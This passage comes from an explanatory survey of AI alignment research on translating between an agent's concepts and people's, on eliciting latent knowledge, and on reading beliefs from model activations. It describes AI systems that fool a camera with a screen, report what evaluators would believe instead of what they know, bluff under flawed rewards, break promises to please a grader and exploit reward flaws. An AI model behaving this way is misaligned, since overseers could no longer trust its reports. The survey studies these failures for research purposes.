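
The agent now prefers A to B and B to C. It is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a fair coin for A or C.

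To find the probabilities, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For the action "move left", a program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the move there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures the remaining differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

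He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best map from ten runs, each end corresponds to the same end in the old model, and the new middle position corresponds to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The right end is therefore still worth 1 and everywhere else 0, as most people would expect.

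The result would be less clear if the goal were to stand in the second position from the left. The middle of the longer corridor would then be worth about 0.5, although nobody has decided whether standing there counts as reaching the goal. The 0.5 could mean that the middle is half as good, or that it is either fully good or worthless and the agent doesn't know which. The program also found several different maps that no small change would improve. If another map gave state B in the table a probability of 0.95, the agent would prefer B to A.

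A deeper problem is that de Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Suppose the old model has one state for carrying medicine, worth 1, and another for carrying a placebo, worth 0, and the robot moves and senses identically in both. A map that swaps them fits just as well, but it would have the robot bring patients the placebo. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

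### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents that give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X1 and X2, but explain the connection between them with different latent variables. They define two properties that a latent variable L might have:

- Mediation: for someone who knows L, X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).
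- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out L. In symbols, L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

A natural latent has both properties. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives a simple example. Someone draws random green and purple lines on paper, and a friend copies only the green lines and adds purple ones of their own. The green lines are redundant because anyone can read them off either picture. They also mediate between the pictures, because you can't learn anything about the purple lines in one picture from those in the other.

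Temperature is the standard example from physics. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, each small region gives almost exactly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one. Temperature is therefore very close to a natural latent over the two regions, whatever variables a scientist uses to describe them.

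The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that knowing a mediator M left some doubt about a redundant variable R, say a 70% chance of "red" and a 30% chance of "blue". X1 and X2 are independent given M, so there would be a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that X1 implied red while X2 implied blue. But R is redundant, so the two observations always imply the same color. M must therefore determine R.

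Suppose that a nurse's concept is a natural latent and that a robot uses some other variable that mediates between the same observations. The nurse's concept is redundant, so the robot's variable determines it, however strange that variable looks. If the robot's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

The converse also holds. The robot might use X1, a full record of the first observation, as its latent variable. X1 is a mediator, because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 from hearing X1 again. To be sure of a translation, the nurse then needs a concept that she could work out from X1 alone. The robot might instead use X2, so she must also be able to work out the concept from X2 alone. Therefore, only redundant concepts are certain to be translatable from every possible mediator.

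The theorem shows that the information exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Even an agent that could translate its beliefs correctly might give a different answer when asked what it believes.

### How much error the theorem allows

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which uses entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

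H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible values)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The conditional entropy H(L | X) is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows X. If H(L | X) is 0, X determines L, and if it is small, X nearly determines L.

In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because it usually matches the majority in the second unless the coin is close to fair. On average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain after seeing the second batch.

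The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is correct but somewhat loose. It weakens as the number of separate observations grows, so two batches of 1,000 flips give a much better guarantee than 2,000 single flips would.

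The same mathematics applies to the nurse and the robot. Over enough afternoons, the nurse may come to think of the corridor as "usually crowded" or "usually clear". The robot has no variable for a constant tendency, but the contents of its urn after 1,000 afternoons also mediate between those afternoons and the next 1,000. The nurse's concept must therefore be recoverable from the urn, and she can recover it by checking whether there are more red balls than white. A more precise concept, the chance of a crowd to many decimal places, is not recoverable, because the urn only narrows that chance down.

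### A case with no natural latent

It takes very little noise to rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose the east corridor has a sensor at each end, and each reports "crowd" half the time. They agree on 90% of afternoons:

| | Sensor 2: crowd | Sensor 2: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1: crowd | 45% | 5% |
| Sensor 1: clear | 5% | 45% |

A redundant variable must have the same value whichever sensor someone uses to work it out. Both sensors sometimes report "crowd", so "crowd" on sensor 1 and "crowd" on sensor 2 must give the same value. But sensor 1 sometimes reports "crowd" when sensor 2 reports "clear", so these readings must give the same value too, and so must the remaining combinations. The variable is therefore a constant. A constant can't explain why the sensors agree so often, so it doesn't mediate, and no natural latent exists.

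"Whether there is really a crowd" could mediate if the sensors made independent mistakes, but it isn't redundant because neither sensor reveals it with certainty. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to older results in information theory. In the example above, the sensors share 0.531 bits of information, but the simplest variable that fully explains their agreement carries 0.873 bits. Even 1% noise removes every exactly redundant variable except a constant.

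The theory is therefore only useful for approximate latents, and a later post in the same series, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how good these can be. It uses a weaker definition of redundancy, which requires only that the second observation add nothing about the latent once the first is known. For example, the bias of a die explains everything that two long runs of its rolls have in common, but the second run always doubles the evidence about the bias, which adds about half a bit however long the runs are. The post finds the same half-bit limit for pairs of normally distributed measurements that are almost identical. Accepting a slightly incomplete explanation can greatly reduce the information about the latent that one measurement can't supply. In one case, leaving 7% of the agreement unexplained reduces it by 40%.

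Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of this weaker kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. In an update to their post on *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in the proof and say the problem is still open.

### What both sides must already share

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that approximate agreement isn't enough, with the example of sending a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the message arrives exactly as sent, while the other is almost certain that what arrives is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is therefore about 50 bits, which is small for a message of this size. Yet the first agent's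 natural latent is the whole message, and the second agent's is empty.

Readers of the post questioned whether this is a defect. They argued that a short scientific paper can rightly change the concepts researchers use, and that people and machines that learn from similar data may seldom disagree in this extreme way. These replies are reasonable but don't restore the guarantee, so anyone relying on it has to show that a robot and its users don't differ like this.

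Limiting the kinds of model that agents can use may help. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies models that, like de Blanc's, have hidden states, actions and outputs. In general, two such models can behave identically and still have very different structures, even if the comparison allows for some error. The results are better for predictive models, in which the current state, action and output determine the next state, and for linear models, whose states are points in a vector space. Each behavior in a large class has a unique smallest model of each kind, and the smallest models of slightly different behaviors map onto it with a small error. Experiments on neural networks have found structure like that of predictive models. Cifuentes suspects that networks tend to form linear models, because their activations are also points in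 a vector space, but nobody has yet found one inside a network.

The agents must also divide the world into the same two observations. Temperature is a natural latent if X1 and X2 are two regions of a gas, but not if X1 is the positions of all the molecules and X2 is their speeds, because the molecules' positions in an ideal gas give no information about its temperature. Similarly, a nurse who divides a shift by patient and a robot that divides it by corridor may find different natural latents.

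Many human concepts may not qualify under any division. Whether a patient has agreed to an operation may depend on one conversation. Someone who missed it can't work out the answer from the rest of the day's events, so consent isn't redundant across the conversation and those events. A robot could predict bed movements and lift traffic very well without representing consent. It may still have learned the concept, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Unfortunately, such concepts often matter most in judging what a robot has done.

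### Whether independently trained networks converge

Despite these limits, Wentworth and Lorell argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Researchers also find interpretable structures in neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents may explain this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the connection between two observations, which should suit a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from either observation alone, so it should be useful when a system can't rely on any single input. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

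They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes approach a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they compared the ten pictures a vision model treated as most similar to it with the ten captions a language model treated as most similar to its caption. More capable language models shared more of these neighbors with the vision models.

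Later research has made this evidence look weaker. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured a 13.5% overlap between the neighbors the models chose from the original set, but only 0.8% when the models chose from 15 million items. With so many items available, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

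*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that at least some of the drop comes from the harder test, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. But Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same type, such as two vision models, stayed stable on the larger sets, so the harder test alone doesn't seem to explain why vision and language models disagree.

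It is less clear whether networks also come to share the overall arrangement of their concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. It corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly matched inputs. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement then largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbors remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that models do agree about larger structures when the test measures only which items are connected, not how far apart they are. Its test linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections and counted the links that two models shared.

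Shi and colleagues doubt both conclusions. About 88% of the shared links in their own tests joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one. They also found that the correction for size can itself remove a trend, because researchers usually report the best score from many pairs of layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. They consider the question of overall convergence open.

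A concept as broad as "car" probably has a counterpart in most capable networks, but finer distinctions need checking one at a time. Convergence between networks is only indirect evidence about human concepts. The networks learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, which may explain much of their similarity. Two networks could also share a concept that no person has.

### A meeting point instead of one right ontology

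All of this work treats translation as discovering whether two sets of concepts match. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) instead argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that neither picture is simply the right one. This argument draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear to someone from a particular position in the world. The paper concludes that designers should build a meeting point where the machine's reasoning remains answerable to what people care about.

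The proposed meeting point uses a distinction from *DOLCE* (2023), a general-purpose ontology for computer systems. Endurants are things that last through time and can change, such as a person or a table. Perdurants are things that happen, such as a tennis match. People would decide which endurants exist, and the machine would work out which events involve them. At the hospital, the staff might specify patients, beds and corridors, and the robot could infer that someone is moving a patient or that a corridor is filling up. The proposal gives people this role because they are situated in the world and accountable for what happens. It does not claim that machines cannot define objects.

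This approach is most convincing for concepts that people partly decide for themselves. Data can't settle who counts as a patient in the robot's care, because the hospital has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. The approach is also compatible with natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for natural latents and name them, and an agreed list of objects could help them divide the world into the same observations. But people would still have to check that the robot applies "patient" to the same people they do.

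The restriction could also hide what a machine has discovered. The robot that predicts jams from lift waits, door openings and shift changes could report that the east corridor is about to fill up, since that event involves a corridor. But if its prediction depended on a kind of object that nobody had listed, the staff would hear the warning but couldn't examine the reason until someone added that kind of object.

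## Training an agent to report its own beliefs and not the ones people would hold

Even when a translation exists, an agent may not give it when asked what it believes. People usually train an agent to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge correct, so it may learn to predict their judgments instead of reporting its beliefs. The two give different answers only when people are wrong about something the agent knows. The problem of training an agent to say what it knows even in those cases is called ELK, after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

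### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The video would look perfect, but the AI could hardly predict it without representing the screen somewhere in its model.

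More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools every camera. They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still in the room. To do this, they add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions by reading the AI's internal calculations. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope it will answer just as honestly in harder ones.

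Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the AI's own model implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If s′ is a state of the world in the AI's model and s is a state in the person's model, the two reporters use these maps:

direct translator: c(s′) = the state s that corresponds to s′

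human simulator: c*(s′) = P(s | what the person would observe in s′)

Suppose s′ is "the diamond is gone and a screen is showing a picture of it". The first map gives "the diamond is gone". The second starts from what the person would see, which is a diamond, and then applies the person's beliefs. Say the person thinks that a theft has a probability of 1% and that a thief would manage to fake the picture 10% of the time:

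P(gone, given the picture) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.001

The human simulator therefore answers that the diamond is safe. If the thief had left an empty pedestal in full view, both reporters would have said the diamond was gone, so training on obvious thefts rewards them equally. If people mislabel some of the training videos, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

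### What a good translation leaves out

Direct translation discards whatever has no counterpart in the person's model. Suppose an agent's model of a hospital includes bacteria, while a nurse's model has only "sick" and "well" patients. Translation reduces many states, with different bacteria in a patient's lungs, to "sick". The nurse can then see only chance in whether the patient gets worse, although the agent could have predicted it. The agent also has to choose one of the two words for cases that fit neither, such as a patient with a few unusual bacteria that will never cause symptoms.

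This loss may be tolerable, because things people don't understand mostly harm them through effects they do understand. The nurse, who doesn't know about bacteria, can still ask whether the patient will be coughing next week. But someone has to think of the question, and the agent has to translate its beliefs into terms she understands. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside and work on a "narrow" version of the problem, in which the question is straightforward and the AI plainly knows that its answer is wrong.

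### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show events as circles, decisions as squares and rewards as diamonds. An arrow between two events means the first influences the second. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides.

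The main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. In the diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the three measurements and from the measurements to the agent's answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers see only the reports the agent sees and can't check an answer about sunshine against the truth. Sunshine is therefore latent for the developers. A variable can be latent for people even when they receive all the agent's data. For example, a drone's operator may get the same laser readings as the drone but not be able to make out any shapes in them.

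The diagram also covers changes in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", but the agent's reward depends on the actual weather. A robustly capable agent, which chooses the best answers after any such change, would stop trusting the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee whose linesmen are right about offside 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their wrong calls, he is honest but not truthful. So is a second referee, whose linesmen are always right, when he overrules a correct call because he believes someone has bribed them. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, describe the opposite failure, in which language models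 assert something false while representing the right answer internally. They made six of seven models more honest by adjusting the activations, without retraining.

Neither referee's problem would affect an agent with enough information to identify the right answer and the capability to use that information. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for such agents. This suggests rewarding true answers, but developers can only reward what an evaluator believes to be true.

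### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

In the proof, the agent earns 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The first theorem for this setting is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, meaning it gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct, regardless of its own beliefs.

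An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it sees that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the answer with the best expected score is then one the agent believes to be false. A robustly capable agent by definition gives the answer with the best expected score, so it is dishonest.

Suppose an inspector checks a hospital robot's answers through a camera with a poor view behind a linen trolley, where the robot's laser detects someone standing. If she misses such people 60% of the time, the robot scores more often by saying that the corridor is empty, but if she misses them 40% of the time, it scores more often by answering honestly. Random slips don't matter either, as long as she is usually right in each situation the robot can recognize. The theorem therefore concerns mistakes that are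 predictable and more likely than not.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how a reward with a predictable flaw can teach small language models to bluff. In its experiment, models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. A model earned a fixed amount, b, for saying "derivable" without a valid proof, even when the conclusion didn't follow. It earned r for saying "underivable" if it also gave a correct list of everything that did follow, which a program could check. Before this training, one model's lists were right 77% of the time. At that rate, when the conclusion didn't follow, an honest attempt would earn 0.77 × r on average, and a bluff would earn b.

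Honesty survived in every run where honest attempts were worth more at the start. When they were worth clearly less, honesty usually collapsed, in the worst cases to 3% honest answers or fewer. In some runs just below the threshold, the models improved quickly enough at making lists to become honest again. The models whose honesty collapsed still distinguished between the two kinds of problem internally. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the activations before this training still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one at least 92% of the time.

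This doesn't contradict the theorem, because here an honest answer could earn extra reward by coming with evidence. Where such evidence exists, rewarding it can make up for an evaluator's blind spot. But the reward can be too large. In a version of the bug-finding task, two models given a very large reward for bug reports ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. And an AI that knows about the screen in front of the camera may have no evidence that people could check.

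### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The second theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares an agent that aims to say what is true with one that aims to say what the evaluator will judge to be true. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers are best for both goals. Both agents get a perfect score, so the score cannot favor either goal. In a new situation where the evaluator is wrong, the two goals require different answers.

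Suppose two agents each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly in training. They then face 100 harder questions. Both agents know all the correct answers, but the evaluator would misjudge 30 of the questions.

| | Score in training | True answers to new questions | Evaluator's score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

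The evaluation simulator gives 30 answers that it knows are wrong. If the same evaluator marked the new questions, the honest agent would look worse, and further training on those marks would make it less honest.

It can be similarly unclear whether a large model is doing what its developers want or what earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose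 between keeping a promise and finishing a task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This experiment measured whose wishes a model follows, not whether it reports its beliefs. But it suggests that real training may favour one of the two goals over the other. In this run, training seems to have moved the model towards following the grader's wishes.

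### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem shows that training might produce the evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that training is indifferent between all agents with a perfect score, since the evaluation simulator is one of them. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, so one of them might reliably produce honest agents, but its developers would need a reason to think so.

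The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. An agent may therefore give dishonest answers even when its beliefs don't need to be translated into the developers' terms. With a mismatch, it can be unclear what an honest answer would be, since the question may be about something that doesn't exist in the agent's model.

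Friedl and colleagues want an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers. Economists have partly solved the different problem of rewarding honesty on each occasion. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by stating what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time.

### Making honesty easier to learn

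If perfect feedback isn't enough, developers could try to make training favor the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues examine many such proposals through a game in which a "builder" suggests a method and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would fail. They reject a method if the breaker finds even one plausible failure.

The builder might start with better examples, in which one person secretly tampers with the camera while another watches the footage, and the first then supplies the correct label. A reporter that imitated the second person would get these cases wrong, but one that imitated a more careful observer, who checked for every trick a person could think of, would get them right. It would fail only on tricks that no person could think of, so people could not supply examples that expose the failure.

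Another proposal is to prefer simpler reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything they see, while a direct translator needs only the meaning of each concept in the AI's terms. For a small AI, the translator may well be simpler. But if the AI's model describes the position of every atom, even answering "how many people are in the room?" may require a complicated translation. The human simulator stays the same size however large the AI's model becomes, so a preference for simplicity might stop working as AIs outgrow human understanding.

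A preference for speed looks more promising. The AI has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look it up, while the human simulator has to reason from the video. The breaker replies that the reasoning needed during training might be easy enough to take very little computation. The builder could also favor reporters that use only the early stages of the AI's calculation, arguing that the AI must work out the theft before it can work out the video. But a thief might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. The AI could then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief takes it, and a reporter that uses only the early stages could answer "safe" at that point.

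Finally, the builder could check whether the agent's reports are consistent. If two thefts were almost identical, but the thief's screen had a visible tear in only one, a human simulator would report only that theft, which should make people suspicious. De Blanc's maps had to pass a related test, in which translating and predicting give the same result in either order. A human simulator would fail this test if the screen was due to tear tomorrow, because translating first gives "the diamond is safe and will still be there", while predicting first gives "the diamond is gone". But if nobody could ever discover the trick, both orders would give "safe", so it would pass. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a reporter could learn to look consistent, though they call this argument far from watertight.

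These counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they give little evidence about how often it would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method could work even in the worst case.

### Changing what the feedback depends on

Another approach is to assume that an agent may simulate its evaluator and ask it to simulate a better one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was, then asked it after training to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one test, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and the reward partly favored agreeing with the user. Models trained without accurate descriptions of the reward accepted nearly half of the wrong answers (47.9% with no description). With accurate descriptions,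 the average fell to 21.6%, but only six of the nine runs learned to use the description. The other three remained as ready to agree as before.

The researchers in this experiment designed the flaw, so they could describe it exactly. Developers who don't know when an AI is fooling them can't do that. The model would have to infer what an evaluator without the developers' blind spots would say.

Feedback could also depend partly on the agent's internals, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. Their theorem about behavior does not rule this out. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may give identical answers in training, but they arrive at them differently. Some evidence suggests that models can report things an evaluator could not see. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model with a second, "honest" persona, trained to reveal what the model knows. The underlying model had learned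 to exploit made-up flaws in its reward, and the honest persona detected this with 96% accuracy. The paper concedes that the persona probably relied partly on shortcuts.

To use an agent's internals as feedback, researchers first have to identify which internal activity represents its beliefs. If they look for a pattern that matches the right answers to easy questions, they may find one that represents what the evaluator would believe, since the evaluator also gets those questions right. They can reduce this risk by including questions that they know the answers to but have arranged for the evaluator to get wrong. This helps with the kinds of deception they can stage, but the agent may know of others.

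### Would a fully automatic solution prove too much?

Some researchers suspect that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. They imagine a method that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no" and that, when trained on a set of easy cases, correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside that set. People could add that case to the set and run the method again. If there were always another case to find, they could repeat this until a few easy examples had led to a perfect answer to every case.

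The researchers find this hard to believe, because the right way to extend a concept often depends on what people care about. Suppose an operation turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Examples of ordinary dogs and diamonds contain no obvious information about this difference, so it is unclear how the method could learn it.

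The proponents acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and critics have found weak points. Endless improvement need not lead to a perfect method. For example, a program that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would handle new cases forever without ever understanding a difficult essay. Critics also object that no real method could be guaranteed never to be wrong. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be 37%.

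Critics also point out that a reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "unclear", and the AI guarding the diamond could choose only plans that clearly leave the diamond in the room. The proponents reply that recognizing an unclear case also requires knowing what people care about. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was clearly healthy.

This reply is persuasive against a method that has to decide for itself how far a concept extends. It is less persuasive against the narrow version of ELK, which needs a true answer to "Will the dog be able to eat?" but doesn't need to settle what "healthy" means. Even given an impossibility proof, people could still study an agent's model piece by piece and decide for themselves how their concepts apply to what they find.

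## Reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity

Even good feedback on an agent's answers can't guarantee that the agent reports its beliefs, so researchers also look for those beliefs in its activations. They first have to decide what would make a pattern of activations a belief. Suppose one activation in the hospital robot's network rises whenever the east corridor is crowded. It could be the robot's belief about the corridor, or it could track the noise level and not affect the choice of route.

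### When an internal state counts as a belief

Some skeptics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution favored reproduction, not truth, but people still keep track of what is true because it is useful, and a language model might do the same.

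The usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't help much with language models. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering a dollar for a correct bet, but a language model can't collect the dollar, and the offer may not affect its answer. But researchers can read and change every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal state, each of which it can meet to some degree.

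- Accuracy: the state should match the truth on questions the network can be expected to get right.
- Coherence: the state should respect logic and survive rewording. If a network strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
- Uniformity: the network should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on plants.
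- Use: the network should rely on the state when it chooses what to write or do.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a method detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth on any list of settled facts. For example, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" would pick out nearly the same statements. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a method that identified true statements from activations with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which showed that it had not been detecting truth.

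Researchers can test whether an agent's beliefs are coherent even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, for example, but it must be either odd or even. Unfortunately, what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, which limits this test. There is also some evidence that internal activity doesn't distinguish true from false statements in a uniform way, since other researchers found that true and false statements about cities differed in one way when phrased positively and in another when phrased negatively.

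To test whether a model uses an internal representation, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes. If they shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Beliefs are harder to test this way than grammar, because their effects depend on the agent's goals. For example, a liar and an honest speaker can both use the same true belief to decide what to say, but they will say different things.

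Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or thinking there is a 70% chance that it is. The central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A method that found only the topic "crowd" in the robot's activations would fall well short, because it couldn't show whether the robot believed there was a crowd, was checking for one, or was processing a nurse's question about crowds.

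### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A probe is a small separate model that predicts something from a network's activations. To build a probe for crowds, researchers would record the robot's activations on many afternoons, label each afternoon "crowded" or "clear", and fit the probe to the labels. Probes take little compute to run, but they need labels and predict only what researchers chose to label. They may also detect something that is only correlated with the label, as the method that failed on negations did.

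A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each pattern stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that make it most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only the rebuilding, so people may not be able to understand the patterns. A label may also describe something that only correlates with the pattern. Concepts rare in the training data may be missing from the dictionary.

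An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, for example because they gave the other model a hidden instruction. It then has to generalize to questions whose answers nobody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift their scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. One explained a model's answer about electronic locks with an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. An oracle could also pick up hints from the question, such as guessing "yes" when asked whether the robot expects a crowd because the question mentions one.

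### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 to get readable text without asking a question. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation and writes a short description of it, called a readout below. The reconstructor, R, sees only the readout and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, training tries to minimize:

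loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A readout's error is the squared distance between the original activation and the one the reconstructor builds from the readout. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two, (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turns the readout "people waiting by the lifts" into (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it turns "wet floor" into (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, ten times that of the first readout.

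Researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 1 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. A perfect reconstructor would score 1.

Training starts with summaries because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 what a model reading each passage must be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, so it learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them. The reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.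 This training raised the share of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4.

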